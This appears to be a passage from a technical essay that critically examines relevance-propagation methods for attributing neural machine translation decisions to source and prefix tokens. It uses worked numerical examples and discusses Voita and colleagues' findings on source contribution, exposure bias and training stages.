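The zero vector is a sensible reference point for attention. If all the match scores are zero, every position gets the same weight, so the rule compares the actual attention with uniform attention.

For three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing the relevance of the first weight among the scores requires the slope of that weight with respect to each score. If p(i) is the weight at position i, the slope is p(1) · (1 − p(1)) for the first score and −p(1) · p(m) for any other score m. The value of the first weight at the reference point is 1/3, which is split equally among the three inputs, so each receives 1/9.

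| Input score | Slope | Slope times score | Equal part of 1/3 | Contribution | Share with alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.445 | 0.111 | 0.557 | 83% |
| 1 | −0.163 | −0.163 | 0.111 | −0.052 | 0% |
| 0 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 17% |

The third score has a negative slope, meaning that raising it would reduce the first weight, but it still gets 17% of the relevance, all from the zero-order term. Raising the second score would also reduce the first weight, but the second score gets no relevance because its negative slope term outweighs its share of the 1/3.

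*AttnLRP* (2024), which proposes a later set of rules, argues against this use of the zero-order term. A softmax over N inputs produces 1/N even when every input is zero, so the paper treats that amount as a kind of built-in bias and lets it absorb relevance. Passing this relevance to the inputs keeps the total constant, but credits them with a part of the output that none of them caused.

The formula also has trouble with sharp attention, because it spreads the relevance it passes back almost evenly over the sentence when the model attends to a single position. With scores of 10, 0 and 0, the first weight is above 0.999 and barely changes when any score changes slightly, so all the slopes are close to zero. That leaves almost only the equal division, and the shares are about 33.5%, 33.2% and 33.2%.

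Slope times input also changes when a constant is added to all the inputs of a softmax, even though the softmax's output stays the same. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0, but the shares for the first weight are now 54%, 18% and 28%. Adding the same vector to every key in a trained model could produce this shift without changing any of its translations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) argues that a newer set of LRP rules has a related problem, because even for simple products the scores can depend on how a program carries out the computation, not just on the function it computes.

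#### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. When the input is the zero vector, only the bias is left, so the zero-order term is the bias divided by the number of coordinates.

Suppose the vector is (2, 2, 0, 0). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1, so the normalised vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). With a gain of 1 and a bias of 0.4, the first output is 1.4. Its slopes with respect to the four inputs are ½, −½, 0 and 0. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the bias adds 0.1 to each. The contributions are 1.1, −0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

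These four numbers add up to 0.4, which is just the bias. The other 1.0 of the output has disappeared from the account. The reason is that doubling or halving the whole vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so moving along the line towards zero does not change the output and the slope terms cancel. (Very close to zero this fails, because of a small constant that programs add to the variance to avoid division by zero.)

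Ali, Schnake and colleagues proved a general version of this in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) for the method that multiplies each input by its gradient. When the method passes relevance back through layer normalisation, it keeps only the fraction 1 − V/(V + ε) of the total, where V is the variance of the coordinates and ε is the small constant added to it. If V is 1 and ε is one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance is left.

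The alpha-beta rule prevents that collapse by keeping the positive contributions, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and scaling them up until they account for all the relevance. Their shares are then about 85%, 8% and 8%. But the approximation is still flawed, because these proportions come from terms that nearly cancel. The third and fourth coordinates are both zero and receive relevance only because the layer has a bias. Ali and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the standard deviation as a constant. Later rules for attention models include this change, among others.

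#### Residual connections

For a residual sum u + v, the Taylor rule gives contributions of u and v themselves, because the sum is 0 at zero and both slopes are 1. If u = 3 comes from the connection that bypasses the block and v = 1 comes from the block, three quarters of the relevance goes to the bypass and one quarter goes into the block. Each of the 512 coordinates has its own split.

The rule with alpha set to 1 can assign relevance to the wrong term when a coordinate is negative. Let u = −3 and v = 1, so that the coordinate is u + v = −2, and suppose the next layer multiplies it by −1. The coordinate then adds 2 to the output and receives positive relevance. This contribution comes from u, and v reduces it from 3 to 2. But the rule gives all the relevance to v, because v is the only positive term in the sum. If u and v are both negative, there is no positive term, and the formula divides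 zero by zero. A program must then either drop the relevance or switch to another rule.

The same reversal can occur in any linear layer whose output may be negative. It does not occur between the hidden layers of a ReLU network, where neuron values are never negative. The theoretical support for the positive-only rule applies to such networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that applying the rule at one layer of a deep ReLU network amounts to a Taylor decomposition of the relevance there. In a Transformer, only the inner layer of the feed-forward network has ReLU outputs. Residual sums, normalised vectors, queries, keys and values can all be positive or negative.

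This seems a more serious weakness than the zero-order term, because it can send relevance to the wrong branch. Voita and colleagues do not report how often this happens in a trained model. Errors in single coordinates may partly cancel when summed over all 512.

### Dividing relevance inside an attention layer

Voita and colleagues describe all the operations in an attention layer except the softmax as linear and apply the alpha-beta rule to them directly. This is straightforward for the matrices that compute queries, keys and values and for the matrix that combines the heads. It is less clear for the match score, which multiplies a query by a key, and for each head's output, which multiplies attention weights by values. All four quantities depend on the words, so each product is linear only if one factor stays fixed. They do not specify how to divide relevance between the factors.

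For example, suppose one coordinate has a relevance of 3 at the residual sum after the attention to the source. The skip connection contributes 2 to the sum and the attention block contributes 4, so the block receives two thirds of the relevance, which is 2. The block's output of 4 is a weighted average over two source positions, 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 1.

If the attention weights are treated as fixed, the values receive the whole relevance of 2 and pass it to the encoder, with 1.875 going to the first source position and 0.125 to the second. This is the signal rule that Arras and colleagues used for gates.

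If we treat the values as fixed instead, the weights receive the same 1.875 and 0.125. Applying the linear rule once for each factor and keeping both results therefore turns a relevance of 2 into 4. *AttnLRP* criticises the rules of Ding and colleagues and of Voita and colleagues for failing to conserve relevance in matrix multiplication.

Dividing the relevance equally between the values and the weights avoids the doubling but changes where the relevance ends up. Each gets 1. The weights' part passes through the softmax to the match scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If the product of queries and keys also splits equally, 0.5 returns to the decoder through the queries and 0.5 goes to the encoder through the keys. The leak at this coordinate is then 1.5 instead of 2, and the encoder's share of the original 3 falls from 67% to 50%.

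The treatment of these products thus directly affects how much relevance the source sentence receives, which is what Voita and colleagues set out to measure.

### Whether the total stays the same

Voita and colleagues require the fractions that a neuron passes to its inputs to add up to 1. Their formula for the alpha-beta rule, like the original, includes the neuron's positive bias in the denominator but assigns no fraction to the bias. When the bias is positive, the fractions therefore add up to less than 1, which violates the requirement. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) restate both the requirement and the formula when they reuse the method in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*.

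With alpha at 1, the messages leaving neuron j add up to

R(j) · (1 − b⁺(j)/z⁺(j)),

where b⁺(j) is the bias if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Negative biases have no effect. The total can therefore only shrink on the way down, whereas under the basic rule a bias can also add relevance.

For example, if h1 in the small network has a bias of 1, its value rises to 4 and the logit to 8 − 3 = 5, and h1 receives a relevance of 5. There are at least three ways to handle the bias when passing this relevance back. Bach and colleagues let the bias absorb its share, and mention that this share can be redistributed to the inputs if necessary. *AttnLRP* lists equal redistribution and also leaving the bias out of the calculation.

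| Treatment of the bias | a | b | Total | Shares of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs its part | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 67% and 33% |
| Part divided equally among inputs | 3.125 | 1.875 | 5 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Left out | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 67% and 33% |

Dividing by the total at the end makes the shares add up to 1 again, which corrects for the lost quarter of the relevance here because a and b lose the same fraction. In a translation model, the inputs may lose different fractions, because relevance must also pass through the encoder to reach a source word.

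If 60% of the relevance passes to the encoder and 40% reaches the prefix, and biases absorb 5% of the encoder's relevance in each of its six layers, about 44% of the original relevance reaches the source words. Dividing by the total that remains gives a source share of 52% instead of 60%. The loss rate is invented for illustration, but an unequal loss like this would lower the source share in every sentence, and a check that the shares sum to 1 would not detect it.

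The error of the Taylor approximation does not reduce the total relevance, because the alpha-beta rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions, whatever that sum is. In the softmax example, the three contributions add up to 0.616, while the actual weight is 0.665. For the layer normalisation, the figures were 0.4 and 1.4. The division conserves relevance in both cases, so conservation at these layers does not show that the approximation is accurate.

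Relevance can also be lost through the way a Transformer represents position. Before the first layer, the model adds a vector that encodes the token's position to each word embedding. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance methods have largely overlooked these vectors, which leads to violations of conservation and a significant loss of relevance. If the backward pass stops at the sum of the two vectors, no relevance is lost, but a token's score covers both the word and its position in the sentence. If the pass continues to the word embedding alone, the position's share of the relevance is lost.

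The code therefore determines how the calculation handles biases, products of two computed quantities, sums without a positive term, and positions. Voita and colleagues released their code, and they thank Wenxu Li for noticing an error in its first version. Two careful programmers working only from the published formulas could get different source shares for the same sentence, so anyone comparing numbers across studies needs to know which code and version produced them.

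In *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, a web article about their work, Voita and colleagues warn that relevance propagation can be inaccurate for individual predictions, for example by underestimating small contributions. They therefore average over 1,000 sentence pairs and compare averages between models or conditions, and they avoid statements of the form "the source contributes x%". Averaging removes errors that vary from sentence to sentence, but not errors that are always in the same direction, such as a larger loss in the encoder. Comparing two models cancels those errors only if they are about equally large in both.

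## Normalising the scores

Voita and colleagues average the source share, which is a ratio, over many sentences. Calculating it involves dividing relevance at several points. Researchers call more than one of these steps normalisation, although each divides by a different quantity and loses different information.

### What each division removes

The denominator in a propagation rule, z(j) in the basic rule and z⁺(j) in the alpha-beta rule, only divides one neuron's relevance among its inputs, so the scores still scale with the logit. In the small network, the alpha-beta scores are 2 for the source word a and 1 for the earlier output word b. They add up to the logit of 3, and doubling the output weights would double both scores.

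To get shares, one divides once more, at the end of each decoding step. Write R(t,i) for the relevance of token i at step t:

share(t,i) = R(t,i) / Σ R(t,m), with the sum running over every source and prefix token m.

The shares of a and b are 67% and 33%. The source share is the sum of the source tokens' shares, so the source and prefix shares always add up to 1. Voita and colleagues reach the same scale by setting the relevance of the top logit to 1. Relevance scores from Captum, a software library of explanation methods, also sum to 1, whereas other implementations return scores that sum to the model's output. Anyone comparing two programs has to check which scale each one uses.

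Shares keep the ratios between tokens but discard the size of the logit. They also don't measure the model's confidence. If the other two vocabulary items had logits of 2.9 and 2.8 instead of 1 and 0, the probability of the chosen word would fall from 0.84 to 0.37. The shares would stay at 67% and 33%, because the backward pass starts from the chosen word's logit alone. A token's share can also change when its relevance does not. If b's relevance rose from 1 to 2, a's share would drop to 50%, even though a's relevance was still 2. A falling source share may therefore mean weaker support from the source or stronger support from the prefix.

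The scores also depend on whether one divides by the logit or by the total relevance that reached the tokens. The two are equal only if no relevance is lost on the way down. In the previous section's example with a bias on h1, dividing by the logit of 5 gives 50% and 25%, so the missing 25% is visible, while dividing by the total hides it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* criticises Voita's method on this point, because its final normalisation step enforces a conservation that the attention rules do not provide. The paper also suggests checking programs that use standard LRP rules by setting every bias in the model to zero and seeing whether the relevances add up to the logit.

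To compare source words across decoding steps, Voita and colleagues divide by the source total alone:

R(t,i) / Σ R(t,k), with the sum running over source tokens k only.

Dividing each source word's relevance by the source total keeps words used late in the translation from looking less important than words used early, since the source share tends to fall as the translation proceeds. If two source words had relevance values of 1.5 and 0.5 out of a total of 3, with the remaining 1 going to the prefix, their shares would be 50% and 17%. Dividing by the source total of 2 turns these into 75% and 25%. Two words with relevance in the same ratio would also get 75% and 25% if the prefix had 95% of the relevance, so this division discards the source share.

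For the contribution of a source position to a whole translation, they add these fractions over all steps and rescale by sentence length:

(S/T) · Σ [R(t,i) / Σ R(t,k)], with the outer sum running over the decoding steps t.

S is the number of source tokens and T the number of output tokens. The relevance of the source tokens sums to 1 at each step and so to T over all T steps. Multiplying by S/T therefore makes the average score per source token 1. Xu and colleagues calculate the same quantity by multiplying each token's fraction at each step by the source length, n, and averaging over the steps. They chose source sentences of 30 tokens, so a token with a score of 1 received an average of 1/30, or 3.3%, of the source relevance, and a token with a score of 3 received 10%.

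Rescaling removes the effect of sentence length, but every step still counts equally, even those where the source hardly mattered. For example, with a two-word source and two decoding steps, the source share might be 80% at the first step, split 75 to 25 between the words, and 5% at the second, all of it on the second word. The rescaled scores are then 0.75 for the first word and 1.25 for the second, whereas adding up the plain shares gives 0.60 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking.

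### Signed scores and shares

The web article *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions* describes the aim as finding each token's share of the total contribution. A share cannot be negative or exceed the whole, but the basic rule's scores of 4 and −1 become 133% and −33% when divided by the logit of 3. Negative shares also make some later calculations impossible. For example, Voita and colleagues use entropy, −Σ p log p, to measure how widely relevance is spread, and this cannot be calculated for −33% because a negative number has no real logarithm.

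Signed shares are also unstable when the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. In the table, only the weight from h2 to the logit changes. It was −1 in the original network.

| Weight of h2 | Logit | Basic rule: a, b | Basic-rule shares | Alpha-beta shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 4, −1 | 133%, −33% | 67%, 33% |
| −1.9 | 0.3 | 4, −3.7 | 1,333%, −1,233% | 67%, 33% |
| −2.1 | −0.3 | 4, −4.3 | −1,333%, 1,433% | 67%, 33% |

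The basic rule's scores change gradually (b's goes from −3.7 to −4.3 between the last two rows), while the shares swap signs. At a weight of −2, the logit is zero, so the shares are undefined. In the last row, a has a negative share even though it raised the logit, because dividing by a negative logit reverses every sign. This can happen in practice, since a model can choose a word with a negative logit if all the other logits are lower.

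The alpha-beta shares stay at 67% and 33% throughout, which is convenient but hides that b's opposition grew more than fourfold.

Near-cancellation can also cause problems within the basic rule. In the middle row, h1's ratio is 6/0.3 = 20, but it multiplies a relevance of only 0.3, so h1 still receives 6. The messages become much larger if a neuron has substantial relevance when its inputs nearly cancel. A sigmoid neuron, for example, has a value of about 0.5 when its inputs sum to nearly zero. If the inputs are 6 and −5.9 and the neuron's relevance is 0.5, the messages are 30 and −29.5. Setting epsilon to 1 shrinks them to about 2.7 each in size, but then only 9% of the relevance is passed on. The alpha-beta rule keeps every ratio between 0 and 1, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* left Voita's method out of its comparison partly because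 of reported numerical instabilities, so bounded ratios in the linear layers evidently do not guarantee stability across a whole Transformer.

Other ways to get non-negative shares give different answers. Setting the basic rule's negative scores to zero at the end gives 100% for a and 0% for b. Taking absolute values gives 80% and 20%, which counts opposition as support. The source share for the same forward pass of the small network is therefore 67%, 80%, 100% or 133%, depending on how negative scores are handled.

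Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, instead remove opposition in each attention block. Their method, ALTI+, is not a form of LRP. It writes the block's output vector as a sum of vectors, one from each input, and measures the distance from each of these to the output. An input's raw contribution is the size of the output minus this distance, or zero if the result is negative. Each raw contribution is then divided by the sum of them all. Size is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, and distance is the size of the difference between two vectors. For example, if the output (2, 1) is the sum of (3, 2) and (−1, −1), the output's size is 3 and the distances are 2 and 5. The raw contributions are 1 and 0, so the opposing input is excluded.

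*LIG* (2026), a method for tracing contributions within single Transformer layers, still uses signed normalisation. It divides each contribution by the change in output that the contributions explain. The resulting scores sum to 1, but they can be negative, and they can be very large when the change is small.

Keeping the sign preserves information, but the sign does not reliably show which words matter. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, language models chose between singular and plural verbs. One measure counted the verb's subject as correctly classified if its relevance was positive, and any other token as correctly classified if its relevance was zero or negative. Random scores reached 50% on this measure, while two versions of LRP reached only 23% to 45% across six models, probably because many words outside the subject also received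 positive relevance.

### A logit is not a probability

In problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey take the score before the softmax as the quantity to explain. In a translation model, explaining this score can credit a word that raised every logit equally and so did not affect which word the model chose. The small network shows how much this can matter.

If we add 2b to the logit of every word in the vocabulary, through a direct connection from b, the logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 5, 3 and 2, but every probability stays the same. The probabilities are unchanged for any values of a and b, so the original and modified networks always make the same choice with the same confidence.

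The explanation still changes. The chosen word's logit now receives products of 6 from h1, −3 from h2 and 2 directly from b. The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance of 5 in proportion to the positive products, giving 3.75 to h1 and 1.25 to the direct connection. h1 passes 2.5 to a and 1.25 to b, so both words end up with 2.5.

| | Original logit | With 2b added to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen word's logit | 3 | 5 |
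| Chosen word's probability | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Basic rule: a, b | 4, −1 | 4, 1 |
| Alpha-beta shares: a, b | 67%, 33% | 50%, 50% |

Under the basic rule, b changes from evidence against the word to evidence for it. Larger additions move the alpha-beta shares further. Adding 14b to every logit would lower the source share to 20%, and adding 14a would raise it to 94%, without changing any translation.

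A trained model could contain such a common term if the output weights of all vocabulary items shared a component. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not by itself determine how large that component is. Comparing the source shares for single logits with those for differences between logits would be one way to find out how much the component affects published results.

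Starting from the probability would remove the common term, but a probability barely changes with the logits once it is close to 1. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the leading word's probability is above 0.999, and halving its logit to 5 only lowers the probability to about 0.987. A source word that supplied half of the lead would therefore barely affect the probability.

### Explaining the choice between two words

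The difference between two logits avoids both problems. A term added to every logit cancels, and the difference does not level off, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

s(chosen) − s(rival) = log [p(chosen) / p(rival)].

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses this difference to explain why a language model produced one word instead of another. After "Can you stop the dog from", the model predicts "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to put most weight on the word just before the prediction, which mainly accounts for the "-ing" form. In a contrastive explanation, the important word is "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

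The same dependence on the rival appears in the small network. Let the logit of the second vocabulary item be h2/3 = 1, and that of the third h1 − h2 = 0. Under the basic rule:

| Score explained | Value | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen word's logit | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Chosen word minus second item | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Chosen word minus third item | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The earlier output word b lowers the chosen word's logit but lowers the third item's logit by more, so it favours the chosen word over the third item. A contrastive score therefore compares the chosen word with only one rival, and someone has to choose that rival from a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens.

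With the alpha-beta rule, the subtraction has to come before the backward pass. Explaining the chosen word and the third item separately, with 2b added to both logits, gives a and b scores of (2.5, 2.5) and (0.8, 1.2). Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves 1.7 for a and 1.3 for b, or 57% and 43%, so the common term still affects the result. Subtracting the two sets of output weights first cancels the 2b and leaves only h1, which gives shares of 67% and 33%.

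Yin and Neubig applied the contrast to two gradient-based measures and to the erasure of input tokens, but not to LRP. In their user study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words the language model GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6% for gradient times input and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. The contrastive scores also agreed better with the words that determine the grammatical choice, such as a verb's subject, but this is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

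Their translation examples are directly relevant to the source share. An English-French model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and next chose the formal "votre" for "your". In the ordinary explanation, only English words stood out. When the explanation compared "votre" with the informal "ton", the French words "Vous" and "pouvez" stood out too, which makes sense because English "your" does not mark formality. Explaining the single logit would therefore attribute to the source a choice that the prefix had partly determined. This is one of five hand-picked examples, so it does not show how often the source share would fall.

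Recent work on language models starts LRP from the logit difference. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains the logit difference between the singular and plural forms of a verb. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model scored a wrong token above a better one, and they subtract the two tokens' output weights before the backward pass. They keep only cases with a difference above 1, partly because changes in numerical precision alone can shift logits by about 0.5. At a difference of 1, the wrong token is about 2.7 times as probable as the better one.

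For their heat maps, they divide each score by the largest absolute score, which would turn the basic rule's 4 and −1 into 1 and −0.25. This keeps the signs and the ranking without presenting the scores as shares of a whole.

Finding a suitable rival token was hard. Tan and colleagues required, among other conditions, that the model return to a correct answer once the rival replaced the wrong token. Across four benchmarks, only 17% to 41% of failures met all their conditions. Finding a rival might be easier in translation when a human translation supplies it, though several different words are often acceptable.

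### The first output word and the start token

At the first decoding step there are no earlier output words, so Voita and colleagues set the source share to 1 and the prefix share to 0, and begin their plots at the second output token. However, the decoder still receives a special start token at that step, and relevance can reach that token's position in the decoder.

In Voita and colleagues' notation, the prefix sum starts at the first real output token. The source and prefix therefore add up to 1 only if the start token's relevance is zero or is excluded before normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues include the start token in the prefix, so their source share at the first step can be below 1.

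If 60% of the relevance at the first step goes to the source and 40% to the start token, the source share is 60% when the start token counts and 100% when it does not. At a later step with 50% on the source, 20% on the start token and 30% on real output words, the source share is 50% with the start token and 62.5% without it. The start token could well receive that much relevance. Tan and colleagues exclude such tokens when they scale their scores because these tokens often receive disproportionately large relevance. They attribute this to attention sinks, positions that receive a great deal of attention whatever their content.

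## How much of a decision goes to the source and how much to the earlier output

Voita and colleagues used the source share to measure how much a translation model relies on the sentence it is translating and how much on the words it has already written. They trained base Transformers on random subsets of the WMT14 English-French data, a public collection of translated text, with 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. Each result is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs of identical length, such as 20 source tokens and 23 output tokens, so a given decoding step is equally far from the end in every sentence. They saw the same patterns at lengths of 16, 25 and 29 tokens. The patterns within a sentence, described first below, come from the model trained on 1 million pairs.

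### From the first word to the last

The source's share of the decision falls as the translation gets longer. Voita and colleagues expected this, because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the model more to keep track of to stay fluent.

Part of the decline may come from the growing length of the prefix. The positive-only rule never gives a token negative relevance, and each step adds a token to the prefix, so the source share could fall gradually even if the model treated every token the same way throughout. With 20 source tokens and equal relevance for every source and prefix token, the source share would be 20/21, or 95%, at the second step and 20/42, or 48%, at the twenty-third.

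The source's share of the relevance drops sharply at the last step, where the model produces the end-of-sentence token. One more prefix token would lower the share by only about 1 percentage point, so the longer prefix does not explain the drop. A plausible reason is that predicting the end of a sentence after a full stop requires little information from the source.

Because all the sentences have the same length, the last step is also the same decision in all 1,000, but at step 10 the model might be choosing a noun in one sentence and a comma in another. An average source share of 60% at that step could come from 60% in every sentence, or from 90% in half of them and 30% in the rest. The average describes the model's general behaviour at that position, but it doesn't explain why the model chose any particular word.

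The source's end-of-sentence token contributes most to the translation as a whole, and the final punctuation mark and last content word also contribute more than the other source tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model uses these tokens to judge the sentence's tone or the distance to its end. The end-of-sentence token could also be an attention sink. Either way, high relevance for this token seems normal. That weakens the 2017 case studies, in which Ding and colleagues found it highly relevant to an omission and to an invented word, although they used a different model and different rules.

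Apart from those three tokens, earlier source words contribute more than later ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that this may be because English and French have roughly the same word order, but that can't be the whole reason. The scores are relative to the source total at each step, so if each output word depended only on its source counterpart, all source words would score about the same. For early source words to score higher, they would also have to remain relevant to later choices.

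The spread of relevance, measured by entropy, also changes during the translation. With natural logarithms, four words with 25% each have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.59. Entropy over the source words rises until about two thirds of the way through the translation and then falls, but it is very high at the final punctuation mark and the end token. Voita and colleagues conclude that the decision to finish requires broader context. However, the source receives little relevance at the end token, so the even spread there could also mean that no source word mattered much.

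The entropy of relevance over the prefix rises with the prefix's length, which the researchers take as evidence that the model uses long contexts. But the maximum possible entropy also rises, from 0 for one token to 3.1 for 22 tokens. If only the last three words received relevance, entropy could not exceed 1.1. Higher entropy would therefore mean that relevance reaches further back, but it would not show that the distant words affect the choice.

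### Changing the prefix

Voita and colleagues next compared three kinds of prefix. A reference prefix comes from the human translation of the source sentence, a model-written prefix from the model's own translation, and a random prefix from the human translation of a different sentence in the evaluation set.

The source share was higher and the source entropy lower with model-written prefixes than with reference prefixes. Machine translations tend to have simpler syntax, fewer rare words and less reordering than human ones, and Voita and colleagues think this simplicity lets the model rely more on the source. The comparison may also involve different sentences, because the model's translation of a source sentence may not be 23 tokens long even when the human translation is.

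Random prefixes greatly reduced the source share at every position, even after a single unrelated token. Source entropy was high and roughly constant. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model "tends to fall into hallucination mode", in which it continues the prefix as a language model would and neglects the source.

This conclusion goes beyond the measurement. They always explain the model's top-scoring item, so a new prefix can change both the shares and the word to which they refer. The small network illustrates the problem. Its first vocabulary item has the logit 2·h1 − h2, and its second has h2/3. Raising the earlier output word b from 1 to 3 changes h1 to 5 and h2 to 9, so the second item now wins by 3 to 1. Under the alpha-beta rule:

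| Value of b | Word explained | Logit | Share of a (source) | Share of b (prefix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First item, the top choice | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | Second item, the new top choice | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | First item, as before | 1 | 40% | 60% |

The source share falls by 67 points if we explain the top choice each time, but by only 27 if we explain the same word. The other 40 points come from explaining a different decision. Something similar probably happens with random prefixes. If the unrelated prefix ends in "in New", "York" is a natural next word, and we would expect most of its support to come from the prefix.

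Replacing the prefix is an intervention, and it shows that the prefix affects how the method divides relevance. But the measured outcome is still a relevance share. A more direct test would hold the random prefix fixed, replace the source sentence and measure how often the model's choice changed. Voita and colleagues don't report such a test or count how many of the continuations were unrelated to the source.

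### Training against exposure bias

In ordinary training, the model always receives a correct prefix from a human translation. When it translates, it receives its own earlier output instead, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In 2020, Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich linked it to hallucination and suggested that it makes models rely too heavily on the prefix, but they did not measure that reliance.

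Voita and colleagues tried two remedies. In minimum risk training, the model produces several complete translations y of a source sentence x, and training makes the better ones more probable. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk:

risk = Σ P(y given x) · Δ(y), with the sum running over the candidate translations y.

The loss Δ(y) is the candidate's negative BLEU score against the human translation. Suppose two candidates have BLEU scores of 0.2 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The risk is then −0.32, and moving 0.1 of the probability to the better candidate lowers it to −0.36. The model went through ordinary training, then about one further pass through the data with this objective. Each source sentence had 50 sampled candidates plus the human translation.

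The other remedy, word dropout, replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. Target-side dropout trains the model on faulty prefixes, while source-side dropout serves as a comparison because it does not address exposure bias.

| Change to training | Source share, model-written prefix | Source share, random prefix | Source entropy, model-written prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Highest of all the models | Lower |
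| Target-side word dropout | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Source-side word dropout | About the same | Lower | Higher |

The word-dropout results are some of the paper's best evidence that the source share measures how much a model relies on the source. A model trained with random words on one side should learn to rely less on that side. With random prefixes, the source share fell after source-side dropout and rose after target-side dropout, as expected. With model-generated prefixes, only the target-side prediction held.

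The higher source share after minimum risk training is harder to interpret. Voita and colleagues attribute it to the removal of exposure bias, but this model also had extra training and a different objective, which rewards whole sentences. A control model with one more pass of ordinary training would have helped separate these causes.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov conclude that models with exposure bias are more prone to over-relying on the earlier output, "and hence to hallucinating". Calling the reliance excessive requires a standard for how much is too much, which a relevance share does not provide. The support for the claim about hallucination comes from Wang and Sennrich's finding that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations. The relevance results are consistent with that finding, but they don't show that the change in source share caused the reduction.

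### More data and more training

Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more sentence pairs generally had a higher source share and lower source entropy, whether the prefixes were human or model-written translations. They infer that training on more data makes a model rely more on the source and become more confident about which words matter.

The models differed in how long they trained as well as in how much data they had. The model with the least data trained for about 57,000 batches of roughly 16,000 source tokens, while those with 5 million pairs or more trained for about 600,000 batches of 32,000, and so processed about 21 times as many source tokens. This is less of a concern because all the models trained until they converged, and comparing only the four largest data sets would remove most of the remaining concern. Separately trained models can also differ in their biases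 and in the common part of their logits. Both affect the source share, and these differences are harder to deal with.

Within a single training run, the source share does not move steadily in one direction. Voita and colleagues describe three stages for the model with 1 million pairs:

1. The source share falls, and relevance becomes more concentrated among both the source words and the prefix words. Most of the change happens here.
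2. The source share rises again, and relevance spreads over more words.
3. The source share and the prefix entropy reverse direction once more, but the changes are small.

After about 20,000 batches, the division of relevance was close to its final state. Training on 20 million pairs added a fourth, slower stage, in which both entropies fell again. The early positions in the sentence changed most.

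In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (2021), Voita, Sennrich and Titov repeated the measurement with the same code on English-Russian and English-German and again found distinct stages. They then examined translations from partly trained models. During the first 500 training steps, the English-Russian model produced only tokens that were among the ten most frequent. Common phrases came next, and words related to the source appeared only later. Translation quality then improved quickly. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, BLEU rose by only 0.4, but the word order kept moving away from that of the source.

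Voita and colleagues interpret the stages as learning the target language first, then something close to word-by-word translation, and finally reordering. The source share falls while the model learns to write common phrases and rises while translation quality improves rapidly. This evidence is stronger than the relevance curves alone because it comes from the model's output. The researchers saw the same order of learning in an LSTM and a decoder-only Transformer, but for those models they looked only at translations, not relevance.

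The source share can be high even when the source does not determine what the model writes. At the start of training, the share is above the low point it later reaches, although a model that writes only ten different tokens can hardly be using the source to choose between words. The high share at that stage probably reflects how activity flows through a barely trained network.

Tourni and Wijaya found further reasons for caution when they applied the same method to translation between English and three other languages, French, Gujarati and Kazakh. They compared models trained on parallel sentences, models trained without them, and models that combined both approaches. Training without parallel sentences relied mainly on back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text into the other language and then learns from the resulting artificial pairs. All the models started from pretrained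 language models.

Tourni and Wijaya confirm that relevance changes non-monotonically during training. Contrary to the earlier finding on the amount of data, however, their models trained with less data had a high source share, which they attribute to the lack of supervision. The two results may be compatible, because their smallest parallel sets had 22,000 pairs, far fewer than the 1 million Voita and colleagues started with. Pretraining may also matter.

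Back-translation was associated with a higher source share for French and Kazakh, but for Gujarati the models trained on back-translation alone had the lowest source share. Tourni and Wijaya conclude that back-translation generally increases the influence of the source, particularly where data is scarce, which does not fit the Gujarati results. They also describe the French models trained only on parallel text as having both high source entropy and focused contributions, which is inconsistent because high entropy means that contributions are spread out.

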